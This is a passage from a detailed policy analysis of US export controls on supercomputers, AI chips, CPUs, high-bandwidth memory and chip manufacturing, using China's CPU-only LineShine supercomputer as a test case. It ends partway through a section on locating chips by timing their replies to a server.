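| One LineShine node | 120.6 | 36.2 | 482 | No |
| Server with eight H100s | 536 | 161 | 7,900 | Yes |
| Server with eight B300s | 10 | 3 | 18,000 | No |

The LineShine node scores 12 times as high as the B300 server, although the server is 37 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. A single B300 has more than four times the node's 16-bit speed. The older GPU server is over the limit, while the newer one is far below it despite being more than twice as fast for AI. A processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic counts as zero under the rule, so any number of them could be added to a cluster without raising its score.

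The formula gives this result because officials designed it to find computers for weapons simulation. But the 2006 reform removed the credit for short numbers, which would have helped the formula identify AI computers. Under CTP, the earlier formula, the B300 server would have scored far above the LineShine node. The US government now covers AI servers through separate rules based on Total Processing Performance, which again gives credit for short numbers.

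### The supercomputer rule of 2022

In October 2022 the US government introduced another limit on whole machines, alongside its first controls on AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in FP64, or at least 200 in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters). That is enough for 400 racks that each occupy a space 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high.

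The definition of a supercomputer doesn't mention GPUs, accelerators or any other type of processor. An exporter needs a license to send certain chips and computers to China if it knows they will go into a supercomputer there, or help someone develop, operate or repair one. Some of these products would otherwise need no license for most buyers. The rule can therefore block sales of ordinary CPUs, as the US government did in 2015 when it refused to let Intel sell Xeons for Tianhe-2.

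LineShine's FP64 peak is 27 times the limit. Dongarra gives 256 nodes per cabinet, which provide about 30.9 petaflop/s in FP64 and twice that in FP32. Three cabinets reach 92.6 petaflop/s in FP64 and four reach 123.5, so the fourth exceeds the limit. Four cabinets also exceed the FP32 limit, at 247 petaflop/s. The whole machine occupies 333 square meters of floor and would fit inside the permitted volume if its cabinets are less than 3.5 meters tall.

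AI clusters can also exceed the limit, but at a much larger size. The next table shows how much hardware this takes, assuming it all fits in the permitted space, and the machine's 16-bit capacity at that size.

| Hardware | Number needed | Limit reached first | 16-bit capacity in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine nodes | 830 | FP64 and FP32 together | 405 |
| H100 GPUs | 1,493 | FP64 | 1,493 |
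| B300 GPUs | 2,667 | FP32 | about 6,100 |

A LineShine-type computer counts as a supercomputer once it has the AI capacity of about 400 H100s, but a B300 cluster counts only once it has the capacity of about 6,100. The rule is much stricter for scientific machines than for AI clusters, and the difference would be far greater without the FP32 limit. Under the FP64 limit alone, a cluster would need 80,000 B300s to count as a supercomputer.

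The volume limit presumably separates dense, tightly connected machines from ordinary data centers with equipment spread over many halls, but it also lets designers avoid the rule by spreading a machine out. To keep every 1,180 cubic meters below 100 petaflop/s, LineShine's builders would have to spread it evenly over about 32,000 cubic meters, the size of a large warehouse. This would be expensive but not absurd. Each extra 100 meters of optical fiber would add about half a microsecond of delay, compared with the 1.07 microseconds Dongarra gives for one hop through LineShine's network. The added delay would noticeably slow programs whose nodes exchange many small messages, but would matter less for those that send data in large blocks.

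### Whole machines and separate parts

Unlike a count of chips, a limit on the whole system's performance covers CPU-only machines and accounts for chip speed, so a builder can't escape it by using fewer, faster processors. Regulators can choose the numerical precision separately, and those who care about AI could set the limit in 16-bit or 8-bit operations.

Complete machines are also fairly easy to trace. In 1997 one of Sun Microsystems' Hong Kong distributors allegedly sold a high-performance computer without a license to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. The computer went back to the United States that November, after the US government discovered the sale. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers around the same time, and after two years of negotiation Russia agreed to move them to a civilian computing center. Inspectors could ask about a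 specific machine at a known address, although China often refused access. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official reported a backlog of about 700 inspections there.

Parts are much harder to track than whole computers. The old MTOPS limits applied to a computer as it left the seller, so they missed clusters that owners assembled afterwards. The 2022 rule is better designed because it applies to the buyer's purpose and covers even a single processor bound for a supercomputer. But the seller has to know that purpose. A distributor that sells a few hundred server CPUs to a trading company may not know where they will end up, and a buyer can divide a large order among many such companies. The problem is realistic, since China's National University of Defense Technology kept buying under another name after 2015. A chip-based license avoids it because the chip needs a license whether it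 is exported alone or in a finished computer, but regulators can hardly require one for every CPU.

Congress's researchers also considered controlling the network equipment that connects separate computers into a cluster. This seems more practical than controlling ordinary processors, because a large machine needs unusually fast links and fewer companies make them. Critics replied that buyers could get most of the equipment from other countries, and industry representatives told GAO that only some high-end products were controllable. Such a control would have had little effect on LineShine, which has its own network. Its builders did not need to import that network or a finished supercomputer, so American leverage over such machines depends on whether China can also make the processors and memory without foreign technology.

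## US export rules for AI chips, and whether they cover CPUs

The main US limit on AI hardware applies to individual chips. Exporters look up their products in a catalogue called the Commerce Control List, which covers powerful processors under entry 3A090. Whether a chip needs a license depends on two numbers calculated from its specifications and on whether it is meant for data centers. Neither number depends on the type of processor, so a fast enough CPU can need a license too.

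### How the two numbers work

Under the first version of the entry, from October 2022, a chip needed a license only if it both scored at least 4,800 on a scale of computing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Designers could avoid the license requirement by slowing the links between chips. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), GPU designers disabled links and some cores so they could keep selling to China. Nvidia's A800 and H800 were products of this kind.

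In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the entry. It had received 43 public comments on the earlier rule, including a complaint that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. The new version dropped the condition about links, kept 4,800 as the main threshold, and added a second measure to catch smaller chips.

The performance scale is Total Processing Performance (TPP). The full entry appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), with this formula:

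TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform each second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so an exporter multiplies the speed on the datasheet by the bit length. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

To calculate a chip's score, the exporter uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims and includes all the processing units on the chip. If different number formats give different scores, the exporter uses the highest. If the two numbers being multiplied differ in length, the longer length counts. Speed gained by skipping zeros doesn't count, which excludes the doubled rate Nvidia advertises for the H100 on matrices with many zeros.

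Nvidia's A100, with 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scores 4,992, so the main threshold is just low enough to include it. But with only a TPP threshold, a designer could cut the A100 in half and sell two chips that score 2,496 each. The second measure, performance density, mostly closes this loophole. It is the chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimeters, counting only dies with modern three-dimensional transistors. The A100's die is 826 square millimeters, so its density is 6.04. Half an A100 would have half the score and half the area, so its density would still be 6.04.

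The entry combines the two measures in four ways:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Half or a third of an A100 would still fall under a.2. A quarter scores 1,248, so the entry doesn't cover it, but a buyer would need four times as many chips and much more networking. A designer can also lower the density by using more silicon, which is expensive. A chip that scores 4,700 would need more than 2,900 square millimeters of logic to fall outside paragraph b, about three and a half times the largest die that current lithography machines can print in one exposure.

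Chip designers still found ways to stay under these thresholds. Nvidia's H20, one of the China-specific chips that CSET lists, scores 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which b.1 begins. Its density of about 2.9 is also slightly too low for b.2.

### "Designed or marketed" for data centers

The rules depend on a chip's market as well as its score. A chip that isn't designed or marketed for data centers falls under neither paragraph if it scores below 4,800. At 4,800 or above, it qualifies for a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which CSET describes as an expedited license. This mainly helps sellers of gaming hardware.

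Exporters of data-center chips need a full license for those under paragraph a and use the NAC procedure for those under paragraph b. Under the 2023 rule, officials reviewed full license applications with a presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations where a license was needed. The presumption of denial depended on where the company was based as well as where the chips were going, so it also applied to a Chinese company's office in a third country.

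A desktop CPU with a small matrix engine therefore falls outside the entry. A server CPU is harder to exclude, because its maker can't plausibly deny that it is for data centers. The same is true of the LX2 processors in LineShine, which were built for a supercomputing center.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the license requirement for chips in paragraph a to the whole world and added controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced AI models.

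The rule gave close allies wide exemptions and most other countries a quota measured in TPP. A typical country could import 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, not counting small orders and chips for specially approved companies. A TPP quota works better than a count of chips because it accounts for differences in speed, and it could include CPUs that score above the threshold. LineShine's 45,360 processors would use 44 percent of a typical country's quota at their highest published score.

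The quotas never took effect in practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's guide to the change, notes that the rescission also removed the controls on model weights and the exception for small orders.

The November rule replaced the worldwide requirement with narrower ones. Exporters already needed licenses for the groups of countries that include China and other destinations of concern. They now also need them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. Shipments there for American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations.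 The same rule introduced the limit on rented computing.

### Selling H200s to China

The US has loosened its policy on selling AI chips to China. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X there in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. Officials now review license applications case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

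The new TPP limit of 21,000 is more than four times the licensing threshold. The government seems to have chosen it to fit AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900. The H200, which has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100, scores 15,832. The separate limit on memory speed makes sense because TPP does not account for memory.

The exporter has to meet several other conditions:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
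- Total shipments to China and Macau don't exceed half the number shipped to American customers for use at home.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment in the United States.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter gives the government a list of remote users in China and seven other places.

The testing requirement brings the chips through the United States on their way to China, which lets the government collect its 25 percent as an import tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the policy in a statement, saying it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

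Officials licensed the sale of more than 879,000 chips under this policy between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee documents reported in Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Tencent received permission for all 150,000 chips it wanted, and Alibaba for 75,000 out of about 950,000.

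Far fewer chips have reached mainland China, because Beijing restricts imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. In November it said it had stopped these shipments, but it has not said why.

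The question of whether the rules cover CPUs is comparatively small, because the chips that Washington approved in about six months have roughly 40 times LineShine's 8-bit capacity and 80 times its 16-bit capacity.

### Does 3A090 include CPUs?

The entry's wording is broad enough to include CPUs. Its paragraphs a and b cover "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units", which describes CPUs and GPUs equally well. A note lists types of chip that the entry includes, among them GPUs, tensor processors, accelerators and application-specific chips. The note doesn't mention CPUs, but "include" normally introduces examples rather than a complete list.

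CSET reads 3A090 as able to cover CPUs but doubts that officials meant it to. The best evidence for this doubt is a neighbouring entry, 3A991.p, which covers a much wider range of slower chips for anti-terrorism reasons. The bureau updated both entries at the same time and mentioned CPUs only in 3A991.p. Officials may have wanted to leave CPUs out of 3A090, or may have thought no CPU would reach its thresholds for years.

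A lawyer for a CPU maker could find some support for exempting CPUs in another note, which refers to chips "excluded" under the note that lists chip types. That wording makes sense only if the list leaves some chips out. But it may be a drafting slip, and it is weak grounds for ignoring the plain words of the thresholds. An exporter who guessed wrong would face penalties, so the cautious course is to treat a fast CPU like any other chip.

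### How many CPUs reach the thresholds?

CSET went through more than 900 AI chip products to see which ones the rules covered. Its study is undated, but the latest events in it are from 2024. The researchers collected specifications from datasheets and news articles and focused on products with a TPP of at least 1,600, checking each one's score, density and market. They couldn't calculate the density of some chips because they couldn't find the die area.

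The study found four CPUs that might need a full license to export to China: three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy and Tesla's D1. Another 13, all Intel Xeon server processors, appeared to qualify for the NAC procedure.

The Xeons are the strongest evidence that the rules have reached ordinary CPUs, because Xeons run websites and databases all over the world. Tesla designed the D1 to train neural networks in its own supercomputer, and many engineers would call it an AI chip. For the Prodigy, CSET relied on the speeds that Tachyum reported.

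Intel and most other CPU makers don't publish a figure for trillions of operations a second, so CSET usually had to calculate it:

operations per core per cycle × number of cores × cycles per second

Multiplying the result by the bit length gives the TPP. This is a theoretical maximum that assumes perfect cooling and no waiting for memory, but the export rule also uses theoretical maximums for GPUs.

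Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, and each core's matrix engine can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. With all cores running at their boost speed of 2.9 billion cycles a second, the chip performs 380 trillion operations a second and scores 3,041. Its two dies measure about 1,530 square millimeters, for a density of 2.0. This score and density put the chip in paragraph b.1 and make it eligible for the NAC procedure.

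At its guaranteed base speed of 1.9 billion cycles a second, the chip would score only 1,992 and fall outside the entry. CSET used the all-core boost speed where Intel published one and the base speed elsewhere, but points out that the bureau has never told CPU makers which speed to use. For a chip in this range, the choice of clock speed alone can determine whether the exporter needs a license.

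### Scoring the LX2

The same formula gives a surprising result for LineShine's processor. Lockwood collected the speeds below from Dongarra's report and from the satellite-image paper by LineShine's early users.

| Number format | Peak speed (trillions per second) | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 60.3 | 64 | 3,859 |
| FP32 | 120.6 | 32 | 3,859 |
| FP16 and BF16 | about 240 | 16 | about 3,840 |
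| INT8 | 960 | 8 | 7,680 |

The first three scores agree, apart from rounding, because halving the length of the numbers doubles the chip's speed. If that pattern held for 8-bit numbers, the LX2 would perform about 480 trillion operations a second and score 3,859 again. The published 8-bit speed is twice that, which raises the score from well below 4,800 to well above it. The exporter has to use the highest score, so on these figures an American company with an identical chip would need a full license to sell it to China.

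No outside measurement confirms the 8-bit speed. Both groups that published training results from LineShine used longer floating-point formats, and the HPL-MxP benchmark doesn't allow 8-bit arithmetic. The export rule refers to the manufacturer's claims, but nobody has named the manufacturer.

Still, the figure is technically plausible. It implies about 1,024 multiplications per core per cycle, which is how many one of Arm's 8-bit matrix instructions performs on rows as long as the LX2's. The corresponding 16-bit instruction performs 512, but the published 16-bit speed implies only 256 per cycle. The LX2 may finish an 8-bit instruction every cycle and a 16-bit one every two cycles, perhaps because integer circuits take up less space.

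Even with the lower TPP of 3,859, the LX2 would probably still fall under 3A090. It would escape paragraph b only if its density were below 1.6, which would take more than 2,400 square millimeters of logic, and its two dies could measure at most about 1,700 together. If they measured less than about 650, the chip would fall under paragraph a instead. The disputed 8-bit speed mainly affects whether the exporter could use the NAC procedure.

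An American company would also have a good chance of meeting the technical limits for case-by-case review. Even the higher score is far below 21,000, and the high-bandwidth memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes a second. The Shenzhen center still couldn't rely on getting such a chip, because it is on the Entity List, which carries a separate presumption of denial.

### Should the government exempt CPUs?

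CSET considered whether the bureau should take CPUs out of the entry. The main argument for an exemption is that China is an important market for American CPU makers, who could otherwise lose revenue they need to stay ahead. Intel earned 27 percent of its revenue there in 2023, although that figure covers all its products. Even a narrow restriction on the fastest models might lead Chinese buyers to expect a wider one and switch early to domestic designers such as Loongson, T-Head or HiSilicon. Those companies would then have more money for development, and the United States would have less influence over what China can buy.

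The argument against exempting these CPUs is that they are useful for AI, mostly for running finished models. Using the CPU alone avoids the delay of moving data to and from a separate AI chip, and programmers find it easier to write code for. Alibaba Cloud advertised Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for this work, and Naver, a South Korean company, moved some applications from Nvidia GPUs to Xeons. A Chinese company that did the same could use its scarce GPUs for training. CSET also expected the share of CPUs above the thresholds to grow, so an exemption that did little harm in 2024 could become a serious loophole later.

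At the time, the researchers knew of CPUs being used mainly to run models rather than train them. LineShine has since shown that CPUs with matrix engines can train models with billions of parameters, which makes the loophole somewhat more worrying. Using it would still be inefficient. By TPP alone, a buyer would need more than five Xeon 8592+ chips to match one H200, and about 4.6 million to match the 879,000 chips that Washington approved.

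Designers can also avoid much of the conflict by disabling the matrix engines in the chips they sell to China. Without its matrix engine, the Xeon 8592+ would use vector instructions that perform 256 8-bit operations per core per cycle, and its TPP would drop from 3,041 to about 380. Most customers who run databases or websites would hardly notice. CSET expects American designers to make such versions quickly, since Intel has done something similar. Intel disabled a set of vector instructions in its 2021 Alder Lake processors, first through microcode (the low-level software inside the chip) and later by physically cutting off the circuits. Regulators would presumably insist on the physical method, because an owner might replace the software.

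The case for an exemption is weaker because Intel could easily sell China ordinary server chips without the part that makes them good at AI, and so keep most of its sales. Chinese buyers might still worry about further restrictions, but an exemption wouldn't remove that worry, since Washington could withdraw it. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 also suggest that it will favour domestic processors whatever the United States allows.

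An exemption for CPUs would also be hard to word. The D1 and Tianhe-3's MT-3000 processor could both pass as CPUs under a loose definition, and designers would have a reason to add a few ordinary cores to an AI chip and call it a CPU. If the government wants to spare ordinary server processors, it would do better to raise the thresholds in paragraph b or let more chips use the NAC procedure. Either change would apply to every type of chip, so officials wouldn't have to decide what a CPU is.

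If CPUs stay in the entry, CSET wants the bureau to publish a standard way of calculating their speed. It also recommends checking the controls on the designs that CPU makers license from others. Unlike most AI chips, which have their own instruction sets, nearly all CPUs use one from Intel, AMD, Arm or the suppliers of RISC-V designs. The LX2 uses Arm's. Restricting new licenses might slow some Chinese designers, but it would have little effect on instruction sets they already use, and RISC-V is an open standard that anyone can adopt. CSET's remaining proposal, a better warning sign for factories that receive suspicious CPU designs, concerns the controls on chip manufacturing.

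### Chips that never leave China

When a Chinese organisation designs a chip, has it made in China and installs it in a Chinese computer, no American exporter is involved and nobody applies for a license. In that case, the LX2's score has no practical effect, whether it is 3,859 or 7,680.

On paper, the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to some foreign-made chips whose makers used American technology, software or equipment. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept this provision's worldwide scope for advanced chips. If the LX2's manufacturer used American chipmaking tools, even a delivery within China might legally require a US license.

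That would give the US government grounds to punish a foreign factory that produced the chip, or a company elsewhere that helped maintain it. It could not stop the Shenzhen center from using chips it already had. Rewriting 3A090 to name CPUs wouldn't change this. The entry already names accelerators, yet Washington cannot control the use of those in China's CNIS machine if they are Chinese-made.

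## Controls on memory and chip manufacturing

The US government can restrict what a factory needs to make chips, including chips that never cross a border and so fall outside export licensing. Fast CPUs and AI accelerators are made on the same production lines and can use the same stacked memory, so controls at this stage work the same way however regulators classify the finished processor. These controls also extend further into China than limits on finished chips do, because Chinese factories still use a lot of foreign equipment.

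### The machines that make chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security restricts the sale of equipment, parts and software for making "advanced-node" chips in China. For processors, including supercomputer CPUs as well as GPUs, "advanced-node" means any chip that is from the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer, or that has three-dimensional transistors.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US jurisdiction over chipmaking machines from other countries. If a machine of a listed type contains even one chip, its seller should suspect that US rules apply, because so many chip factories use American tools. If wafers can move between two connected buildings and one of them makes advanced chips, sellers must treat both as advanced unless they can show otherwise, which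 makes it harder to hide an advanced production line behind an older one. Suppliers of design software need a license if they know a customer will use it for an advanced chip made in China.

Chinese factories can't buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so they print fine circuits with older deep-ultraviolet ones, exposing the same layer several times. Each pattern has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometers, which slows production and ruins more chips. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on products that improve the resolution or alignment of these older machines. Such controls can limit output and raise costs even if they don't stop production.

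### The control on high-bandwidth memory

The December 2024 rule also added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to entry 3A090, as paragraph c. The bureau said that nearly all advanced chips for AI data centers use HBM and that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM. Exporters had to comply from December 31, 2024.

The control uses a measure called memory bandwidth density:

bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimeters

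Exporting an HBM stack to China requires a license if its score, which is its bandwidth divided by its area, is above 2. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that threshold. Chip designers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more stacks of a smaller, slower kind at little extra cost. Dividing by area prevents this because a stack with half the bandwidth and half the area gets the same score.

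The analyst Jon Peddie reports in *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* that each of LineShine's LX2 processors has eight memory stacks, so one stack holds 4 GB and delivers about 500 gigabytes a second. Nobody has published the stack's area, but HBM stacks typically cover 100 to 120 square millimeters, which would give a bandwidth density between 4 and 5 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. The stack would need an area of at least 250 square millimeters to fall outside the control.

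Officials presume denial of licenses for buyers headquartered in China and approval for foreign companies operating there. American and allied suppliers can send slower HBM, with a density below 3.3, to packaging plants in China without a license if they account for the stacks. If more than 1 percent go missing, the supplier has to find out why or report it. In an order as large as LineShine's, 1 percent would be about 3,600 stacks, enough for 450 LX2s. The LX2's memory is probably too fast for this exception.

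Paragraph c applies only to memory sold separately. Once someone attaches the memory to a processor, the rules for that processor apply instead. The control therefore affects the company that assembles LX2s, but not LX2s that already exist.

If a Chinese factory made the memory, the equipment controls are the relevant ones. HBM consists of layers of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. The December rule classed DRAM as advanced if a stack held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. Six weeks later the bureau lowered the limit to 0.20, because the original figure came from a theoretical industry roadmap and missed some real products. It also began classing any DRAM die with more than 3,000 vertical connections as advanced. If the LX2's 4 GB stacks are a typical size, they hold about 0.3 gigabits per square millimeter, which is close to the old limit and clearly above the new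 one.

### The foundry rule

Many chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. A restricted buyer could lie to the foundry about a chip's performance. The foundry may have trouble checking, because it is hard to work out a chip's speed from its design files and the contract may forbid the foundry from examining them. A buyer can also order small dies and have another company package several of them into a chip that exceeds the limits.

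In January 2025 the bureau reversed the burden of proof. Under its rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that any processor made at 16/14 nanometers or below, or with three-dimensional transistors, is a data-center chip under 3A090.a. There are several ways to overcome the presumption, but the LX2 would very probably not qualify for any of them.

| Grounds for overcoming the presumption | The LX2 |
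|---|---|
| The US government has approved the designer, or the designer is from Taiwan or certain other countries and meets reporting conditions | Fails if the designer is Chinese |
| The foundry, packaging the chip outside China, or an approved packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Almost certainly has more |
| The same company confirms that the chip has no HBM and fewer than 35 billion transistors in 2027, or 40 billion from 2029 | Has HBM |

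A foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter, then adding up the results for all the dies in the package. This method suits enforcement because the foundry knows both numbers without relying on the customer.

Nobody has published the LX2's die area, but its caches give a rough idea of its transistor count. Dongarra lists 28.5 megabytes of second-level cache for each of the chip's eight clusters of cores. At the usual six transistors per bit, those caches alone need about 11.5 billion transistors. For the chip to stay under 30 billion, everything else would have to fit into about 61 million transistors per core. Fujitsu's A64FX, the processor in Fugaku, has around 150 million per core outside its second-level cache, even though it has no matrix engine.

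The bureau's initial list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Intel and Apple. Until April 13, 2026, other designers from Taiwan and certain partner countries could qualify if they gave the foundry information about themselves and their chips. After that date, they also had to apply for approval, and their temporary status would last only 180 days. Foundries had to send the government quarterly reports on these designers and the names and quantities of their chips, so officials would learn about new chips before anyone installed them.

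The Bureau of Industry and Security published these terms in January 2025 and later corrected the foundry rule's license requirement. The rule also built on the worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government has since abandoned.

The 2025 rule also solves most of an earlier problem with screening CPUs. Before 2025, foundries were supposed to investigate designs that had both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. CSET pointed out that this warning sign would miss most CPUs, because very few have HBM, and recommended one that didn't depend on memory. Under the 2025 rule, a CPU without HBM faces the same 30-billion-transistor limit as any other chip until 2027, and a slightly higher limit afterward. The LX2 is one of the few CPUs that do have HBM, along with Fugaku's processors and some Intel Xeons.

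The foundry rule's definitions leave very little room for a CPU to fall outside it. The rule works well on companies such as Taiwan's TSMC, which have a lot to lose if they break US law. A Chinese foundry already under US restrictions has much less reason to obey.

### Who made the LX2?

Dongarra's report doesn't name the LX2's manufacturer or its fabrication process. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* says the builders couldn't get EUV machines or capacity at TSMC, so the obvious domestic candidate "by elimination" is the 7-nanometer-class process of SMIC, China's largest foundry. It adds that nobody has documented the chip.

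SMIC is a sensible guess, but the argument for it assumes that the controls on foreign foundries worked. The bureau wrote its 2025 rule because those controls hadn't always worked and it had seen persistent attempts to get around them through intermediaries and shell companies. LineShine's hardware development began in 2023, so there was time to place a disguised order before the rule took effect, though no public evidence suggests that anyone did.

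Press coverage makes the case for Huawei as the designer look stronger than it is, because several reports rely on one analyst, Peddie, who gives no evidence for the attribution. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer*, like ITPro, traces the claim to Peddie, and it suggests two alternatives, a joint design with the Shenzhen center or a separate state-backed developer. Peddie does report that the project's first phase used 100 Huawei servers with 12,800 cores, but this shows only that the center was a Huawei customer, as many Chinese institutions are.

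Even less is known about the memory. Each of the LX2's stacks transfers 500 gigabytes a second, close to the speed of HBM2E, a generation from about 2020. But each holds only 4 GB, while the big foreign suppliers' HBM2E stacks usually hold 8 or 16 GB, so the LX2's stacks might be an early Chinese product or a special order. They might also have come from a stockpile, because until the end of 2024 a Chinese company that wasn't under US sanctions could generally import HBM. Li Xiaoli, a Shenzhen science official whom Peddie quotes, said LineShine showed "complete self-reliance and controllability across the entire stack". If that includes the memory, China was making HBM in useful quantities by 2025 or so, which would matter more for AI than the supercomputer does. But Li was promoting a local project and offered no details.

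### How many LineShines could China build?

The number of processors is better documented. The core count in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) implies 45,360 LX2s, which contain 90,720 processor dies and about 363,000 HBM stacks. Peddie puts the whole installation at 47,000 CPUs.

That many dies would take only a small part of the output of a large chip factory, which processes tens of thousands of wafers a month. If each die measured 600 square millimeters, about 90 would fit on a standard wafer. The machine would need around 2,000 wafers if half the dies worked, and about 5,000 if a fifth did. The die size and both yields are assumptions.

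*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, cites researchers who expected the new US licensing policy to let China buy just under a million Nvidia H200s. That was more than twice the number of comparable accelerators that Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026, which implies a total domestic output below 500,000. The estimate is secondhand and doesn't define "comparable", so it supports only rough calculations.

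If one of those accelerators takes about as much factory capacity as an LX2, LineShine's processors equal at least 9 percent of a year's production, though the builders probably spread the work over more than a year. If China made only LX2s, it could build at most 11 such machines a year. Their combined 16-bit capacity would match that of about 120,000 H100s, while 500,000 accelerators as fast as the H200 would match 500,000 H100s. China would lose about three-quarters of its new AI training capacity by switching production to LX2s, so the switch makes little sense for a government short of AI chips.

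Memory could impose a tighter limit. LineShine's 363,000 stacks would be enough for 60,000 accelerators with six stacks each, as on the H200. But six of these small stacks would hold only 24 GB, far too little for a large language model, while the H200 has 141 GB. LineShine may have taken little memory from AI chipmakers if the Shenzhen center used stacks they didn't want, but if the same production line could have made larger stacks, building the machine meant that fewer AI chips could be made.

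### Did export controls fail?

Peddie thinks LineShine "proves export controls didn't stop China's HPC [high-performance computing] ambitions". In his view, the controls rested on the idea that China couldn't make much progress without advanced GPUs and fast network links, and its engineers got around this by building a huge machine from CPUs. The machine uses none of the 230 AI processors his firm tracks. Peddie wrote before the June ranking and warned that the claimed speed needed independent validation. The official HPL score has since removed most of the doubt about it.

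His claim that China built LineShine entirely from domestic components goes beyond the evidence. Nobody has shown where the memory came from, and a processor from a Chinese foundry might still depend on American tools. The bureau held in January 2025 that making advanced-node chips requires US technology, software and tools. LineShine doesn't disprove this, since its builders may have used equipment that China had bought earlier.

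Others doubt that the machine matters much for AI. Experts told Reuters (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026) that the result may reveal more about Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than about its position in AI. The Tom's Hardware article on China bypassing the GPU bans compares LineShine with Colossus, xAI's cluster of Nvidia GPUs. It assumes that Colossus has a peak of 497.9 exaflop/s and would sustain about 15 percent of that, as LineShine did in training. The result is around 75 exaflop/s, nearly 50 times LineShine's sustained rate. This ratio is uncertain because the peak is unofficial and the article doesn't state its numerical precision, but a much smaller ratio would support the same conclusion.

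Much of the disagreement arises because the controls have more than one purpose. Tang and Tran note that Washington has never settled whether it wants to cap China's capabilities, slow their growth or influence how they develop. The bureau has cited both weapons design and advanced AI. A weapons laboratory can do a great deal with one excellent computer, so limits on volume help little once China can make 45,000 good processors. A company training frontier models needs several hundred thousand chips, and newer ones a couple of years later, so the same limits could hold it back considerably.

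Peddie is largely right about simulation, where the controls have at best delayed China. LineShine is weak evidence that the controls have failed for AI, because it is small and China may not be able to make many more like it. A laboratory could probably identify the foundry and the memory supplier by taking apart a single LX2. A second machine of the same size within a year or so would be stronger evidence that production is no longer a serious constraint.

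## Proposals to register and locate AI chips

An export license covers a chip's delivery to an approved buyer, but officials have no routine way to find out where the chip goes afterwards. Several proposals would track chips after the sale, either by checking where they are or recording what they do. All need a list of chips to track, and most of the lists were written with accelerators in mind.

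### Locating a chip by timing its replies

GPS is a poor way to locate AI chips because satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data center and an owner could fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that the most promising method is to time the chip's response to a message. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the message, the chip proves its identity with a secret key stored in its circuits, and the server records how long the exchange takes.

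No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip's distance is at most

*d* = *vt*/2,

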